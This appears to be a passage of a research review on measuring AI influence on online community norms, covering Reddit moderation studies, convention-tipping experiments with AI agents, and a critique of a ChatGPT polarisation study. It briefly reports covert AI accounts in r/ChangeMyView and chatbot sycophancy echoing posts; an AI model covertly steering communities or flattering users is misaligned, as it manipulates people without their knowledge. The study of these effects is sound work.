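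*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem with using rewrites to test reward models, programs that score chatbot answers in place of human judges. A language model asked to change only the sentiment of a text might also correct its typos. The paper's remedy is to rewrite twice. To study formality, a researcher would have the model make a casual text formal, then turn that formal rewrite back into a casual one. The researcher then compares the two rewrites, which should share the model's habits, rather than comparing the original with its formal rewrite. This works if the side effects are the same in both directions, which may not be true for formality because formal rewrites tend to be longer and casual ones shorter.

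People can also read the comments themselves. For *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), a study of AI-generated support in health communities, three coders examined 50 posts from five subreddits, choosing posts whose comments had received widely differing scores. They wrote down why members might have preferred some comments to others, then agreed on a list of norms. This keeps an AI's preferences from influencing the list, but it is slow, and the coders still have to guess at the voters' reasons.

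### Asking members directly

Surveys can reach some of the people who don't vote. In *Making Online Communities ‘Better’*, Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2021) asked 212 members of 627 subreddits to describe their communities' values in their own words. They condensed the answers into nine values, including safety, trust and variety, for a larger survey. In *What Makes Online Communities ‘Better’?* (Weld, Zhang and Althoff, 2022), 2,769 members of 2,151 subreddits ranked the values by importance, rated the current state of each and said whether they wanted more or less emphasis on it.

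For studying AI influence, it is useful to ask members separately about their community's current state and the changes they want. If members report that a forum has become more polite and also want less emphasis on politeness, they see a change they don't approve of. Moderators wanted their communities to be 56.7% less democratic than other members did, so a moderator's view of whether an AI account is welcome may be a poor guide to other members' views.

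Surveys can also be biased, because people may describe what they aspire to instead of what they enjoy. In an example from Li and colleagues, annotators comparing two suggestions of something to watch may choose *Planet Earth* over the more entertaining *Love Island* because it seems more respectable. Surveys also take a lot of work to repeat. Weld and colleagues needed at least 15 responses before a subreddit's average stabilized, and few of the subreddits in their survey could have reached that number. Even 15 responses are too few to detect slow change. If ratings on an 11-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, the average of 15 responses has a standard error of about 0.5, so a real shift of half a point would be hard to tell from chance.

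## Moderators who changed norms on purpose: r/science, r/ChangeMyView and Reddit's 2015 bans

Most of the shifts in language and approval described so far were unplanned, which makes it hard to say why they happened. But moderators, and Reddit itself, have sometimes changed members' behaviour on purpose, or tried to. Researchers know what they did and when, so these cases give some idea of how large a real change is, and how much of it comes from existing members behaving differently rather than from members joining or leaving.

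### Posting the rules in r/science

In 2016 the subreddit r/science, which discusses new research, had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2019) describes a 29-day randomised trial that the moderators helped to run. A program pinned a notice to the top of randomly chosen discussions of journal articles.

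Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* quotes the notice, which warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice, and added that all 1,200 of them "encourage respectful discussion". The notice therefore stated an injunctive norm and threatened to enforce it. The moderators changed the subreddit's code so they would not know which discussions had the notice, since knowing might have made them stricter or more lenient there.

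The trial covered 2,190 discussions and 18,264 comments by people commenting in r/science for the first time. Without the notice, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of complying with the rules. The notice raised that chance by about 8 percentage points and increased the number of newcomer comments by 70% on average.

An eight-point difference is a *d* of about 0.16, below the usual threshold for a small effect. A researcher would need roughly 600 independent comments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

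It is also unclear whether the notice changed anyone's behaviour. Matias could observe only people who commented, so the notice may have attracted better-behaved commenters. Suppose newcomers write 100 comments without the notice, of which 52.5% comply with the rules, and 170 with it, of which 60.5%, or about 103, comply. If the first 100 comments were the same as before, the extra 70 could account for the whole improvement if about 72% of them complied. That seems possible if the notice appealed to people who like strict moderation. In this example, moderators would also have more comments to remove, about 67 instead of 47.5.

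In his first analysis, from 2016, Matias used a slightly larger sample and estimated the effect at 7.3 points for newcomers and 2.2 points for all commenters. Newcomers wrote about 30% of the comments, and 30% of 7.3 is 2.2, so the regulars may hardly have changed. This calculation is rough because the notice also brought in more newcomers, who break the rules more often and so lower the overall compliance rate. Newcomers were also the most open to change on the beer-review sites.

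In the same analysis, the notice increased newcomer comments by 59% in ordinary discussions but reduced them by 65.5% in question-and-answer sessions with scientists. There were only 24 of these sessions, their notice was longer and worded differently, and Matias had not planned the comparison. Even so, the result suggests that an average over a whole forum can combine opposite effects.

Messages about norms don't always work. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, tested seven kinds of message on 4,081 people using an imitation social media feed. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. Part of the reason may be that the experimental site, unlike r/science, didn't have 1,200 moderators backing the messages.

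### Removing comments in r/ChangeMyView

On r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. (Researchers later ran covert AI accounts there.) Each comment that moderators remove for breaking the rules counts as a formal warning, and three warnings within six months bring a temporary ban. In *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) asked whether people behave better after their comments are removed, using records of 22,788 removals that the moderators gave them.

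Because people who have just broken a rule differ from people who haven't, the researchers first compared each commenter's behavior before and after the incident. They examined 2,752 cases, using the ten comments on either side. Afterwards the commenters broke fewer rules, swore less, commented more often and changed more people's minds. But their rule-breaking had been rising before the removal, so they may simply have posted the offending comment at their angriest and then calmed down.

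Srinivasan and colleagues used delays in moderation to separate the effect of a removal from the effect of cooling off after an outburst. About 40% of removals came more than two hours after the comment. Suppose Ana and Ben each post a rude comment, and moderators remove Ana's after two hours and Ben's after three. Both comment again one hour after their rude comments, and once more after two and a half hours. By that last comment, both have had the same time to cool off, but only Ana has been warned. The change in Ana's behavior between the two later comments, minus the change in Ben's, estimates the effect of the removal.

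This comparison is fair only if the delay is unrelated to how people behave. Moderators might, for instance, deal with the worst offenders first. The researchers therefore paired authors whose delays were as close as possible, and checked that the two groups broke rules at similar rates before the first removal. They found 775 pairs who had commented in other discussions during the delay, and 1,139 who had commented in the same one.

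Removal reduced rule-breaking in both settings. It had no significant effect on swearing, and the researchers could not attribute the rise in persuasion to it. In the same discussion, authors wrote longer comments after a removal, but so did authors whose comments were still awaiting removal. An early version of the analysis, which lacked that comparison group, showed rule-breaking eventually increasing.

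The result for rule-breaking is credible but narrow. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the study as exploratory, and they tested many outcomes, though the rule-breaking result passed the usual 5% threshold in both settings. They could examine only each person's next comment, so they don't know how long the improvement lasted. People whose comments were removed also left the subreddit at somewhat higher rates than others. The study doesn't capture this possible turnover effect because it covers only people who kept commenting.

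### Closing two hateful subreddits

In 2015 Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked overweight people and had over 150,000 subscribers, and r/CoonTown, a racist forum with over 20,000. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) followed everyone who had posted at least five times in either one. It matched each person with a user who posted in related subreddits but not in the banned ones, and whose account had a similar age, total comment score and number of posts.

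| Group | Users | Became inactive | Deleted their account |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/fatpeoplehate | 22,211 | 21.15% | 12.00% |
| Matched users | 22,211 | 10.49% | 11.18% |
| r/CoonTown | 3,347 | 19.33% | 21.30% |
| Matched users | 3,347 | 15.69% | 13.39% |

If no account counts as both inactive and deleted, each ban drove away about 11.5% of the forum's users beyond those who would have left anyway. In July 2015, after Reddit dismissed a popular employee, 2,278 subreddits shut down in protest and activity fell across the site. The matched users matter because, in a simple before-and-after comparison, some of that drop would have looked like an effect of the bans.

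Chandrasekharan and colleagues counted hate words in the posts of users who stayed on Reddit after the bans. They listed the 100 words most distinctive of each banned forum, then hand-picked those used mainly as hate speech (18 for r/fatpeoplehate and 23 for r/CoonTown). Before the bans, each forum's users used these words more than their matched users did. Afterwards the gap shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for r/CoonTown. With the full lists, which included words such as "IQ" and "cellulite", it shrank by 82% and 59%, so the paper's headline figure of "at least 80%" depends on the hand-picked words.

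Departures could account for some of this, because the analysis assumes that the bans did not affect which users stayed, but they are unlikely to account for most of it. Even if 40% of r/CoonTown's users left, those users would need to have written nearly nine tenths of the hate words for their absence alone to cause an 81% fall.

The rest did not necessarily change their views. Much of the fall probably came from losing a forum where such language was normal. In the other subreddits where they became more active, their use of hate words did not change significantly, and neither did that of the people already there. At least 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate also appeared on Voat, a rival site where equivalents of both banned forums continued as before.

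These were also extreme cases. *When the Echo Chamber Shatters* (Trujillo, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2021) points out that most studies of Reddit bans covered only one or two subreddits, often chosen for their notoriety, and that many reported an average change without looking at differences between users.

### What carries over to an AI participant

Members know that moderators can delete their comments or ban them. An ordinary AI account has no such authority. It can make a way of writing look common or reward it with replies, but members can ignore it without penalty, so its influence should be weaker than a moderator's. However, the r/science notice was a single comment per discussion for a month, while an AI account may contribute to every discussion for years, so its effect could exceed eight points. The eight-point figure is more useful for testing monitoring methods, because a method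 that would miss a shift of that size among newcomers will probably miss diffuse influence too.

Timing is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the share of newcomers' comments that follow the rules normally varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 2 points. If it rises by 8 points in the month moderators post a notice, that is four standard deviations and hard to overlook. If an AI account produces the same rise over a year, the share goes up by two thirds of a point a month, well within the usual variation. Twelve months of data might still reveal the trend, but its timing would not connect it with the AI.

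If whoever runs the AI account cooperates, researchers can use randomisation to make up for the missing start date. A program could randomly choose which threads the AI may reply in, just as Matias's program chose which threads got the notice. This would work best for studying newcomers, since regulars read both kinds of thread.

One way round this is to randomise people between separate forums. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (2025) did so with six new subreddits over four weeks. Two had moderation that emphasised civility, two paid people to take part and two were controls. With only two forums per condition, however, one quarrelsome member could noticeably affect the result, and people recruited for four weeks don't have the habits of long-standing regulars.

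Researchers could also adapt the Ana and Ben comparison to an AI account that answers questions after random delays, by comparing members who have received an answer with members still waiting. This would measure the immediate effect of a reply on the person who got it, but not the slow effect of hundreds of replies on everyone who reads the forum.

### Rule changes, complaints and departures

Changes to the written rules or the moderation team are easier to date than changes in tone, so they might help a moderator tell when an AI account has unsettled a community. *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (Smith and Hill, November 2026) examines how often such changes happen and what tends to accompany them. It covers 316 mostly large subreddits that had been through a public conflict involving moderators, using snapshots taken about every 37 days between September 2020 and May 2022.

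The rules changed in 10% of the periods between snapshots, and the moderation team changed in 31%. At least one of the two changed in 36%, or three to four periods a year. Calmer communities may change less often, but in communities like these, an AI account that arrives gradually over a year will almost certainly overlap with a new rule or a new moderator, and either could be the real cause of a change in behaviour.

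Smith and Hill then tested whether complaints and departures were associated with these changes. They counted negative mentions of moderators, which a language model had identified with 72.4% accuracy. In an otherwise typical subreddit, the chance of a change in rules or moderators was 22% with 0.10 such mentions a day and 38% with 1.23. The chance barely varied with departures, from 32% when no active users left to 33% when 2.2% did.

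The measure of departure is unreliable. It counted people who had posted at least three times a week for six weeks and then stopped for at least three weeks. That includes people on holiday and people whom moderators had banned, and the estimated relationship sometimes changed direction with other cut-offs. The study is also correlational. An unpopular new rule could provoke complaints in the same period, although complaints were also associated with changes in the following period.

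If members dislike what an AI account is doing to their forum, the moderators will probably respond to those who complain but may not respond to those who quietly leave. An absence of rule changes is therefore weak evidence that members are content. A monitor should count departures directly and ask some of the people who left why.

### Reddit's Rules Hub

In August 2026 Reddit gave AI some of the moderators' authority. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) describes Rules Hub, an optional tool in which a language model judges whether a post or comment breaks the intent of a subreddit's rule. Reddit's older tool, Automod, mostly looks for particular words and patterns. Moderators still write the rules, and for each rule they can have suspected violations sent to them for review, filtered or automatically removed. They can also test a rule on old posts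 before switching it on, and look up why the model acted.

Moderators from more than 700 communities had tested the tool before the announcement. Reddit then opened it to newly created subreddits and planned a wider release later in 2026, but said it was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. According to The Next Web (2026), Rules Hub and other new tools will eventually take over enforcement from Automod.

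As of early December 2026, no study of how Rules Hub affects members' behaviour appears to have been published. The staged release would suit a difference-in-differences study, with communities that haven't yet switched it on as the comparison group. But the first 700 or so communities were not a random sample, and their moderators may have been unusually active or overworked. New subreddits also have no earlier behaviour to compare with. Reddit could solve both problems by randomising the order in which established communities that want the tool get it.

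Other changes at the same time could distort the results. Reddit also announced that the old version of its site would require a login, and Social Media Today reports that Reddit was hiding more content from people who are not logged in. The comparison group should account for most site-wide changes like these. It would not account for the effect of moderators relaxing their limits on new accounts when they adopt the tool, because that would change who posts in their communities but not in the comparison group.

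The number of removals would be a poor measure of success, because the tool changes who judges the comments. In a hypothetical forum, members submit 1,000 comments a week, and 100 of them break the rules. If moderators and Automod catch 50, then 50 of the 950 visible comments, or 5.3%, are violations. If Rules Hub catches 80, the figure is 20 out of 920, or 2.2%. The share of visible comments that break the rules falls by more than half, although members are writing exactly what they wrote before. The AI has produced a composition effect by removing text instead of adding it.

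To find out whether members have changed, researchers would need everything people submitted, including what the tool removed. The public can't see removed comments, but moderators can share them, as those of r/ChangeMyView did. Researchers could apply the same version of the model, with the same rule, to comments from before and after the switch. They could also have people check a sample, in case members had only learned to get past the model. The comparison between warned and waiting authors would work where Rules Hub sends comments to a queue, but not where it removes them at once, because nobody would have time to write anything between submission and removal.

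Rules Hub could also change a norm without anyone editing a rule. "Be civil" leaves open whether sarcasm is allowed, and if the model always removes sarcasm, members may come to regard it as uncivil. Researchers could test this by choosing 100 borderline comments before a community gets the tool and asking the same members every few months which ones they would allow. If their answers moved towards the model's decisions, while answers in communities still waiting for the tool did not, that would be good evidence that the AI had changed what people approve of.

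## Small groups in experiments: how many committed members or AI agents change a convention

An ordinary AI account has no moderator powers, so it can influence a group only by taking part in the conversation. This influence is hard to measure on a live forum because nobody controls how many such accounts there are. In an experiment, researchers can set the number.

### Ten groups and a face to name

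In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired the members at random and showed both partners a picture of a face. Each partner earned 10 cents if they typed the same name for it and lost 10 cents if they didn't. They then saw each other's answers. Every group soon settled on one name.

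At that point, planted members began typing a different name, such as "Mary", and never changed their answer. In the five groups where planted members made up 21% or less, people who tried the new name eventually went back to the old one, and on average only 6% of the other members were using it in the final round. In the other five groups, the planted share was 25% to 31%, and 72% to 100% of the other members took up the new name. In one pair of groups, a single extra planted member made the difference between failure and success.

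In this game, the critical mass (the smallest committed share of a group that can overturn its convention) was therefore between 21% and 25%. Chance is unlikely to explain such a clean split between five failures and five successes.

### Why a quarter was enough

Centola and colleagues explain the switch through memory. In their model, each person uses whichever name they have seen most often in their last few encounters. With a memory of 12 encounters, the model correctly predicted about 80% of people's choices.

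Suppose 21% of a group always say "Mary" and everyone else still uses the old name. The chance that an uncommitted member heard "Mary" in at least seven of the last 12 encounters is about 0.5%. With 25% committed, the chance is 1.4%. Members who switch then say "Mary" to their own partners, which makes further switches more likely. Once a fifth of the uncommitted members have switched, "Mary" comes up in 40% of encounters (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2), and the chance rises to 16%.

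Members also switch back when they happen to meet a run of people using the old name. The two flows balance when

p = C + (1 − C) × q(p).

Here C is the committed share, p is the chance of hearing the new name in any one encounter, and q(p) is the chance that a member heard the new name in most of their last 12 encounters, with ties counting as half. When C is 21%, the flows balance with about 2% of uncommitted members using the new name. When C is 24%, they balance at about 7%. Above 24.2%, they balance only when nearly everyone has switched. In Centola and colleagues' simulations, large groups tipped at the same point.

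### What moves the threshold

The researchers stress that the 25% figure depends on the game. In their simulations, the critical mass is only a little over 10% if people remember four encounters, but about 40% if they remember 100. If people like the new convention twice as much as the old one, fewer than 10% can be enough. If they like the old one twice as much, a committed minority can still change the convention, but it has to be larger.

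The movement of committed agents can matter even more. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulated populations in which each agent copies the majority of its neighbours. Committed agents who stayed in one place had to make up roughly 25% of the population to change the convention. When they occasionally swapped places with a neighbour, the threshold fell by about a factor of ten, because they kept reaching new neighbourhoods. An AI account that can reply in any thread is more like the moving agents than the stationary ones. Because the simulation leaves out values and sanctions, its very low thresholds are a reason to be cautious about the 25% figure but shouldn't replace it.

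It is also unclear whether to count accounts or replies. In the memory model, people respond to encounters, so one AI account that writes a quarter of a forum's replies could have the same effect as a quarter of the members. But people in the naming game could not tell who their partner was, while forum members can see that 40 replies came from one account and may treat them as a single opinion.

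Simulating the forum with language models would not settle these questions. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports that groups made up entirely of AI agents form conventions that a minority can overturn. However, the critical mass depends on the model. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested committed minorities of 10% to 40% in groups of 24 agents, using nine models that had formed a convention. The smallest minority that usually overturned the convention was 20% for two models, 30% for two and 40% for three. No minority succeeded in the other two. In a game about sharing money, people typically give less over time, but only one of 11 models did.

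### Language models in human groups

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with groups that mixed people and AI agents. Each group had 24 members and played 40 rounds. In every round, randomly paired members saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of geometric pieces, and each described it in one English sentence. They then saw each other's sentence and a similarity score, which determined their pay. The people, recruited from Chinese universities, knew that some partners might be AI but not how many.

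The researchers measured consensus as the average similarity in meaning between all members' final descriptions, using embeddings.

| AI share | AI agents | People | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 24 | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 3 | 21 | 0.751 |
| 33.3% | 8 | 16 | 0.534 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.594 |
| 75% | 18 | 6 | 0.725 |

Consensus was slightly stronger with three agents than in the all-human group, much weaker with eight or 12, and strong again with 18, so the effect did not rise steadily with the share of agents. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a few agents adapt to the people, and a large majority of agents draws the people towards its own descriptions, but in between neither side adapts enough. Still, when agents made up at least a third of the group, people moved significantly further towards the agents' starting position than the agents moved towards the people's.

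The recovery at 75% is partly due to the makeup of the group. A group of 24 has 276 possible pairs, and with 18 agents, 153 of those pairs are two agents and only 15 are two people. The agents had the same training and described the figure alike from the first round, so their agreement with one another counts for more than half of the score.

Judging by the number of participants, there was also only one group for each share. In a game where an early "rabbit" can catch on by chance, two all-human groups might differ a lot. Consensus also stayed low in two more groups with eight agents told to be either more accommodating or more stubborn, which gives the dip at one third some further support. But consensus was 0.725 when the eight agents used a smaller, weaker model. Changing the model therefore mattered about as much as changing the share, and 12.5% is not a safe level for other communities.

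### From "rabbit" to "triangle"

The agents affected concepts (clusters of similar descriptions) as well as words. For each word that lasted into the final rounds, the researchers counted who had used it soon after it first appeared, then adjusted for the number of people and agents. A score of 50% means that agents contributed in proportion to their numbers. When a third of the group was AI, the agents scored 60.7% for words, which corresponds to about 44% of the early uses, but only about 36% for concepts. When 75% of the group was AI, their score for concepts reached 100%.

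Members typically described the figure as a sitting rabbit in the group with three agents, but listed triangles and squares in the group with 18. The average score for how far a description compares the figure to something real, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.80 to 0.05. These averages include the agents' sentences, so the change among the six people may have been smaller.

If this order of events holds elsewhere, a forum may pick up an AI account's vocabulary while still thinking about its subject in the old way, so a change in vocabulary would be a useful early sign for monitoring. The account's consistency also matters. When the researchers told the eight agents to stick to their own phrasing, consensus fell by a further 9.6%, but the agents' influence on concepts relative to words more than doubled.

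After the game, people reviewed nine of their rounds, guessed whether each partner had been human or AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. Overall, they were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, when they thought the partner was AI. In the group with 18 agents, the difference reversed. Chen and colleagues describe this as initial resistance that gives way to pressure to conform. But they compared groups with different shares of AI rather than early and late rounds, and the reversal comes from six people. People may also have guessed "AI" because they disliked a description.

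Those six people agreed less with their group's final description than people in the group with three agents did. If that result holds up, a group can converge on language that its human members don't much like.

### Cooperative and selfish bots

A public goods game tests something closer to a social norm, because cooperating costs the individual money. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) analysed the choices of 236 people who had played ten rounds of such a game in groups of three people and one bot. Each player received 100 tokens a round and chose how many to put in a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. Each token in the pot therefore earned the group 1.5 tokens but returned only 0.375 to the player who gave it.

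The study had a 2×3 design. The fourth player was described as either human or AI, and followed one of three strategies:

- giving everything every round
- matching the group's previous average
- giving nothing

Contributions began at 40 to 50 tokens and gradually fell to 30 to 40 in all six conditions. Average contributions differed by 0.4 tokens between the labels, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 5. The bot's strategy made no significant difference either. People gave more when others had given more in the previous round, whichever label the bot had.

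This is weaker reassurance than it seems. Five tokens is about 0.24 standard deviations, and diffuse influence could easily be smaller than that. The 236 people played in only about 80 groups, and members of the same group affect one another, which the main analysis doesn't fully account for. The estimates for strategy also hold constant what the others gave in the previous round, although that is the main way a bot could influence anyone. (The raw averages differed little too.)

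Most importantly, players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell who had been generous or selfish. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that online communities often hide individual behavior in a similar way. That may be true of vote totals, but most forums show a name beside every comment, and the label might matter more there.

### Asking what the group thinks is right

Mutzner and colleagues tested whether the bots had changed what people considered proper by asking participants to rate how socially appropriate it was to give 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 tokens. On a four-point scale, the average rating rose from 1.3 for giving nothing to 3.21 for giving 50, then levelled off at about 3.45. These ratings form a return potential curve like Jackson's, and the curve was almost the same for both labels.

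The question follows a method from Krupka and Weber's *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, in which people rate how appropriate an action is and earn money if their rating matches the most common one. This gives them a reason to report what they think the group believes instead of their own opinion. Mutzner and colleagues' paper does not mention paying for matching answers, so their version may have lacked this incentive.

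On the repair forum, a researcher could ask members to rate five replies ranging from very blunt to very polite, and pay them for matching the most common rating. Unlike votes, the answers would show what members think others approve of. The researcher would have to specify whose ratings to match. In *When in Rome* (Krupka, Weber and colleagues, 2022), people rated behaviour such as arriving late while trying to match the ratings of either someone at the same university or someone from a group defined by birthplace. The researcher could similarly ask forum members to match the ratings of long-standing members and newcomers separately.

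The method does not reveal members' own views, as Andrighetto and Vriens (2022) note in *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*. To learn those, researchers would need to ask a second question, with no payment for matching. Comparing the two sets of answers would reveal misjudgements like those of the landlords who underestimated one another's tolerance.

### After the AI has gone

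Mutzner and colleagues also tested whether cooperation carried over. After the ten rounds, each person played one round of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner they believed was from their previous group. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and defecting earns a player more whatever the other does. Roughly half to two thirds cooperated, depending on the condition. People who had given more earlier were more likely to cooperate, and this pattern was the same for both labels.

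That doesn't show that a norm persisted, because generous people would probably cooperate in both games anyway. The bots had also barely changed behaviour, so there was little effect to carry over, and the test came only minutes later. An experiment without AI offers better evidence of persistence. *People conform to social norms when gambling with lives or money* found that people's choices about moral risks moved towards their group's, and that the effect was still there three days later. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, which ran for 30 days, found that groups facing a higher risk of collective loss developed stronger norms, which eroded less when the risk changed.

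In the memory model of the naming game, if everyone has switched to "Mary" and the planted members leave, everyone still remembers "Mary" and the convention survives. If only 2% have switched, they soon revert. Pausing an AI account on a forum for a month or two could therefore show whether members would keep up a new habit without the account's constant example. Centola and colleagues never withdrew their planted members, so this prediction is untested.

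### Watching members instead of the average

Near a threshold, the usual before-and-after comparison can be badly misleading. Suppose the repair forum has 500 regulars and an AI account promotes a new way of opening replies. If the forum behaved like the naming game, about 11 regulars would use the new opening when the account supplied 21% of encounters, and about 37 would at 24%. Slightly above that, nearly all 500 would eventually switch. A study at 21% could correctly find almost no effect, and a moderator might wrongly conclude from it that a little more AI would be harmless.

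The forum's average would move by only a few points before the jump, and ordinary monthly variation could hide that. Tracking individual members would be more informative. A monitor could record when each regular first uses the new opening, whether they still use it a month later, and how many other people they have seen using it. If scattered members try it and soon revert, that would suggest the old convention is holding. If more members start using it after seeing it from other people, not just the AI, and keep using it, the change may be starting to sustain itself.

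AI-text detectors can only roughly estimate the AI share of a real forum, and nobody knows in advance the critical mass needed to change a convention there. Whether individual members are adopting a new convention is therefore a better warning sign than whether the AI share is nearing a particular percentage.

### How far a name resembles a value

Players in the naming game had no reason to prefer one name to another, their convention was only minutes old, and their pay depended entirely on matching. A forum member who keeps writing bluntly loses no money when others turn polite, so the pressure to switch is weaker. Andrighetto and Vriens explain that knowing what others do can be enough to sustain a convention, but a norm that demands some sacrifice usually also depends on what people think others expect of them. Forum members can defend such a norm by rebuking or downvoting people who break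 it, or by asking a moderator to step in. They can also leave, and the experiments with paid groups don't show how that kind of turnover affects a norm.

The experiments therefore apply best to habits that work mainly because they are shared, such as whether beer reviewers write "aroma" or "S". They are weak evidence about whether an AI account could persuade a forum to tolerate insults.

Tipping can still happen when people prefer one option over another. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) had people choose between blue and green, with a reward for matching. Blue was worth more to everyone at first, but green gradually became worth more to some. A model with a threshold of 35% correctly predicted in 23 of 24 cases whether the group would switch. When participants could choose the penalty for not conforming,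 they set it too high, and groups got stuck with a norm that had become bad for them.

A forum's norms may therefore not reflect what its members want now, a possibility that VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* also raises. If most regulars are tired of sarcasm but each thinks the others enjoy it, a few polite AI replies might be enough to end it, and members might be glad. The same jump in politeness would be much less welcome on a forum whose members like sarcasm. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to ask members privately what they prefer before the AI arrives.

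## Reddit's largest political forum after ChatGPT: separating AI text from changes in people

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) compares comments on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It reports that comments became more ideologically divided but less toxic. Toxicity also fell among comments that a detector classed as human-written, which could mean that AI had changed how people behave.

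The study, first released in January 2026 and revised in August, covers 6,882,091 posts and comments by 334,002 people, from three months before ChatGPT's release to three months after. The researchers measured the change over this period and subtracted the change over the same months one year earlier. This difference-in-differences method, which uses the forum's own past as the comparison group, removes seasonal patterns but assumes that the two years would otherwise have been alike.

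The researchers included only people who had commented between June and the start of December 2021, so newcomers could not account for the results. The drawback is that newcomers are the people most likely to adapt.

### Scoring comments with the language of Congress

To measure political slant, Wang and colleagues looked for phrases that one party used more than the other in the 2021 records of the US Congress. Democrats favoured "gun violence" and "voting rights act", while Republicans favoured "illegal immigration" and "gas prices". They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). They then averaged each person's scores from June to December 2021 and classed the person as liberal-leaning, neutral or conservative-leaning.

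This measure is crude. At least half of the comments score exactly 0, and someone who attacks "voter ID laws" gets a conservative score for mentioning them. The researchers compared their scores with those of seven machine-learning programs that rate political text, and none explained more than 0.1% of the variation. By this measure, conservative-leaning authors also wrote more of the comments than liberal-leaning ones, which is surprising for a forum reputed to lean left.

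### Polarisation from the comparison year

Relative to the year before, liberal-leaning people's comments moved 0.0030 to the left after ChatGPT's release, and conservative-leaning people's moved 0.0026 to the right. Both shifts are less than 0.09 standard deviations. The researchers call them substantial because they would move a median comment into the most extreme 30% on its side, but so many scores are close to zero that even a tiny shift moves a comment past many others.

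The published estimates also make it possible to work out the change in each winter separately:

| Authors | Change in winter 2021–22 | Change in winter 2022–23 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Neutral | +0.0002 | −0.0001 | −0.0003 |
| Conservative-leaning | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |

Comments barely moved in the winter ChatGPT came out. Nearly all of the difference comes from the previous winter, when both sides moved towards the centre.

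The most likely reason is the way the study classified people. Someone who commented twice in autumn 2021 and happened to mention gun violence would be classed as liberal-leaning. If their winter comments were about something else, they would score 0 and seem to have moved to the centre. This effect, called regression to the mean, affects the comparison year because the classification used comments from that autumn. It doesn't affect the ChatGPT year in the same way, so subtracting one year from the other makes the two sides appear to have moved apart.

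The effect was about four times larger among people who had commented least. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that occasional commenters were using ChatGPT. But an average of two or three comments is noisier than an average of 200, so it regresses more toward the mean. For these people too, the difference comes almost entirely from the comparison year.

The researchers ran three falsification tests, each of which assumed an earlier release date for ChatGPT. Moving the release back a year gave estimates of +0.0033 for liberal-leaning people and −0.0030 for conservative-leaning people. Moving it back six months gave +0.0036 and −0.0020, and moving it back three weeks, to the day of the midterm elections, gave −0.0009 and −0.0004. The researchers conclude that the forum was not already polarising before ChatGPT's release.

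However, a fake release date should give an estimate near zero, and two of the fake dates give estimates about as large as the real one, with the opposite sign. Regression to the mean would also explain this. When the fake date is in 2021, the autumn used to classify people falls in the "ChatGPT" year instead of the comparison year, which reverses the bias.

Wang and colleagues do say that they found a deviation from the 2021 pattern, not an absolute divergence. Classifying people by their comments from early 2021, before either comparison period, would show how much of the result remains.

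### Replies that echo the post

The proposed mechanism is that ChatGPT helps people agree with whatever they are answering. Wang and colleagues classified replies as AI-assisted or human-written and found that the AI-assisted ones moved further towards the slant of the post they answered. This happened whether or not the person replying shared that slant. Replies to one's own side therefore became more partisan and replies to the other side less so, and the first effect was larger overall. The researchers link this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to go along with what a user has written.

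That is plausible if people paste a post into ChatGPT and ask for a reply. AI tools can also change the stance of a person's own draft. But the replies classed as AI-assisted were also longer, and a long reply is more likely to repeat the post's phrases, even to argue with them. Comments from 2021 offer a check, because the same detector would class some of them as AI-assisted even though they predate ChatGPT. If those misclassified comments echoed posts just as strongly, ChatGPT could not be the reason.

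### How AI-text detectors work and err

Some AI-text detectors are models trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Others need no examples and measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Fast-DetectGPT, one of these, compares how probable each word is under the model with the average for words the model could have generated at that point.

For example, suppose the model gives four next words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. They carry 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits of surprise, so the expected surprise is 1.75 bits. Chatbots tend to choose likelier words than people do, so the average surprise of their text is lower. The detector adds up the gaps between expected and actual surprise over the whole text, then divides the total by the standard deviation that chance would produce.

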